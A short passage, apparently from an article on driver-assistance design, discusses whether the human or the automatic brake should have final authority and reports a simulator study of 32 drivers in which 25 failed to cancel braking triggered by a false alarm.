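A shared-control system also needs a rule for whether the human or the automation has final authority. If a driver can override the automatic brake, one who confuses the pedals can still hit the obstacle. But false alarms become dangerous if the brake can override the driver. In the simulator study with 32 drivers, the car also braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. The drivers could have cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of them didn't manage to, although half of the participants had received the kind of information found in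 a car's manual.
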